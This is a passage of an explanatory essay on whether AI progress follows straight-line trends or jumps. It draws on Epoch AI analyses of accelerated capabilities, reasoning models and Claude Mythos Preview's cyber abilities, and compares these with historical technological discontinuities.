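The same gap separates two views about extending trends. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a straight-line trend in how well models predict text is little help, because nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to which level of chess skill. joelbkr's *Straight lines on graphs* replies, in effect, that people who distrust such lines tend to change their minds after the lines have proved more accurate than their own guesses several times. Both views can be right, as with GPT-3, whose loss was predictable even though its new abilities were not.

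### Reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Even with good data, it is hard to tell whether recent AI progress included a jump or only accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of a speedup in three: a broad index of capabilities, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete, measured on a logarithmic scale. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Superconductors showed a similar pattern, with a jump and a faster rate arriving together. But for any single measure, several curves that bend upward without a jump fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

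Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the scale. If the length of task that models can complete doubles from 5 hours to 10, the latest model has added as many hours as all earlier models combined, but on a scale of doublings the gain is one more step of the usual size.

In April 2026 Anthropic saw a leap in the hacking ability of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it gave access only to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their software. Two months later, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws, so even within hacking the size of the leap depended on the skill. Epoch AI made its estimate while events were still unfolding, so hindsight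 had less chance than in most of the historical cases to influence which trend it used.

Seven months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but that threshold suits technologies that change slowly. If hacking ability doubles every four months, being seven months early means being about 3.4 times as capable as expected, while being ten years early would take 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. Before 1945, explosives took about 500 years to double in power, so the same 3.4-fold gain would have counted as a jump of almost 900 years.
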